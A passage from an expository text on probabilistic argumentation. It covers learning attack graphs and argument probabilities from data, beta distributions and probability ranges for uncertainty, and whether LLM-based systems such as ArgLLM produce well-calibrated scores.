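Riveret and Governatori tested the method on artificial data from a graph with 12 arguments, for which there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of attacks. The method needed fewer than 100 distinct labellings to recover the graph, provided the data were varied enough. But these data contained no errors, whereas human judgments often depart from grounded semantics. If someone accepts B and rejects A because of private knowledge, the method may infer an attack from B to A that does not exist.

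An agent can learn the probabilities from observed acceptances, even when some of the relevant facts are hidden. *smProbLog* can fit unknown probabilities this way and illustrates the method with a burglar alarm. The numbers in that example also work for a graph in which B attacks A and the agent wants to know A's bias, the belief in A before considering B. Suppose that in 100 observations B is accepted 50 times, A 14 times and neither 36 times. When B is accepted, A is rejected whatever its bias, so those 50 observations contain no information about that bias.

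The program starts with a guess, say 0.4, and uses it to fill in the 50 uninformative cases. The new estimate is (50 × 0.4 + 14) / 100 = 0.34. Repeating the step gives 0.31, and the estimates converge to 0.28, because A appears in 14 of the 50 cases without B. A appears in only 14% of all observations, so an agent that used this frequency as the bias would count B's attack twice.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities

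An agent may also need to know how far to trust a probability. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of climate change reports, which grade a finding both by how likely it is and by how confident the experts are. The paper represents both grades with a beta distribution, a distribution over the possible values of a probability. Its two parameters, α and β, act like counts of evidence for and against. Its mean is μ = α/(α + β) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1).

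Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.05. The first can describe an agent with no evidence and the second an agent with plenty of evenly balanced evidence, a difference that is lost if each agent's belief is recorded only as 0.5.

Baroni and colleagues also propose a new way to evaluate a graph. They draw a random set of arguments, including each independently with its own probability, and calculate the chance that the set is an extension of the full graph and contains A. In the metro example, C, B and A have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the only grounded extension is {A, C}. A therefore gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, whereas the constellations approach gives 0.56. The remaining 0.84 is the probability of drawing a set that is not an extension. If we ignore those sets, A has a probability of 1, as it does with probabilities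 on extensions.

Some of their published figures for the constellations approach are wrong. In their main example, the argument b has a mean probability of 0.89 and no attackers. Under their definition, b is accepted whenever it is present, so its mean acceptance probability should also be 0.89, but the published distribution has a mean of 0.55.

Hadoux and colleagues use beta distributions to describe differences between people. For the argument that everyone should help pay for universities because they benefit the whole economy, they combine two distributions. One, with a weight of 0.85, is centred near 0.5, and the other is concentrated on extreme views. More data would make the shape more accurate but would not reduce the disagreement between people.

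An agent with too little information for a beta distribution can use a range of probabilities instead. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* (Straßer and Michajlova, 2023) compares two conferences. The first will allow online attendance if there is a wave of COVID, which has a probability of 0.7. Nobody knows how likely it is to allow online attendance without a wave, so the probability of online attendance is between 0.7 and 1. The second conference will allow it if there is a wave but not otherwise, so the probability is exactly 0.7. Both arguments for online attendance rest on the premise that there will be a wave, but Straßer and Michajlova consider the first stronger because its conclusion could also be true without one.

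Daniel Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while that of drawing yellow is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If we treat every number of yellow balls as equally likely, yellow also has a probability of 1/3, so an agent that keeps only this average has no reason to prefer red to yellow. People tend to prefer betting on red, and an agent that keeps the range can do the same or look for more information before it bets.

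### Arguments and scores from language models

Language models can now write the arguments in a graph. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) evaluates such a graph with grounded semantics, which requires no probabilities.

Other systems ask the model for scores. *MArgE* (2025) describes the steps of ArgLLM, a system that Freedman and colleagues developed to check whether claims are true:

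1. The language model writes a tree of arguments for and against the claim.
2. It gives each argument a base score, which represents the argument's strength before considering the others.
3. A formula combines the base scores with the effects of supporting and attacking arguments.
4. The system judges the claim true if its final score is at least 0.5.

*ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive system for this kind of reasoning. ArgLLM needs no additional training, whereas the system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) learns to generate and score arguments.

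These base scores are defined as numbers on a chosen scale, not as probabilities, and the definition doesn't specify what event a score of 0.8 would measure. The final score is more clearly connected to an event, the claim being true, but the systems use it to produce a verdict of true or false. Counting correct verdicts does not test whether the scores are good probabilities. A system that gave 0.51 to every true claim and 0.49 to every false one would always reach the correct verdict, but its scores, read as probabilities, would mean that every claim was about as likely to be true as false. For the scores to work as probabilities, about 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 would have to be true.

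*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) examines the scores as degrees of belief that a claim is true. It compares ArgLLM with asking the model directly and with telling it to think step by step. In ArgLLM, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, writes one for and one against each of those, and then scores all six arguments and the claim. Rational degrees of belief in a claim and its negation must sum to 1, but the formula does not guarantee this because the model writes and scores a new set of arguments when given the negation.

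The formula may also count objections twice, if the model's score for the claim already accounts for them. And all six arguments may depend on one false assumption in the model, just as the lawyer's ten arguments all depend on one witness.
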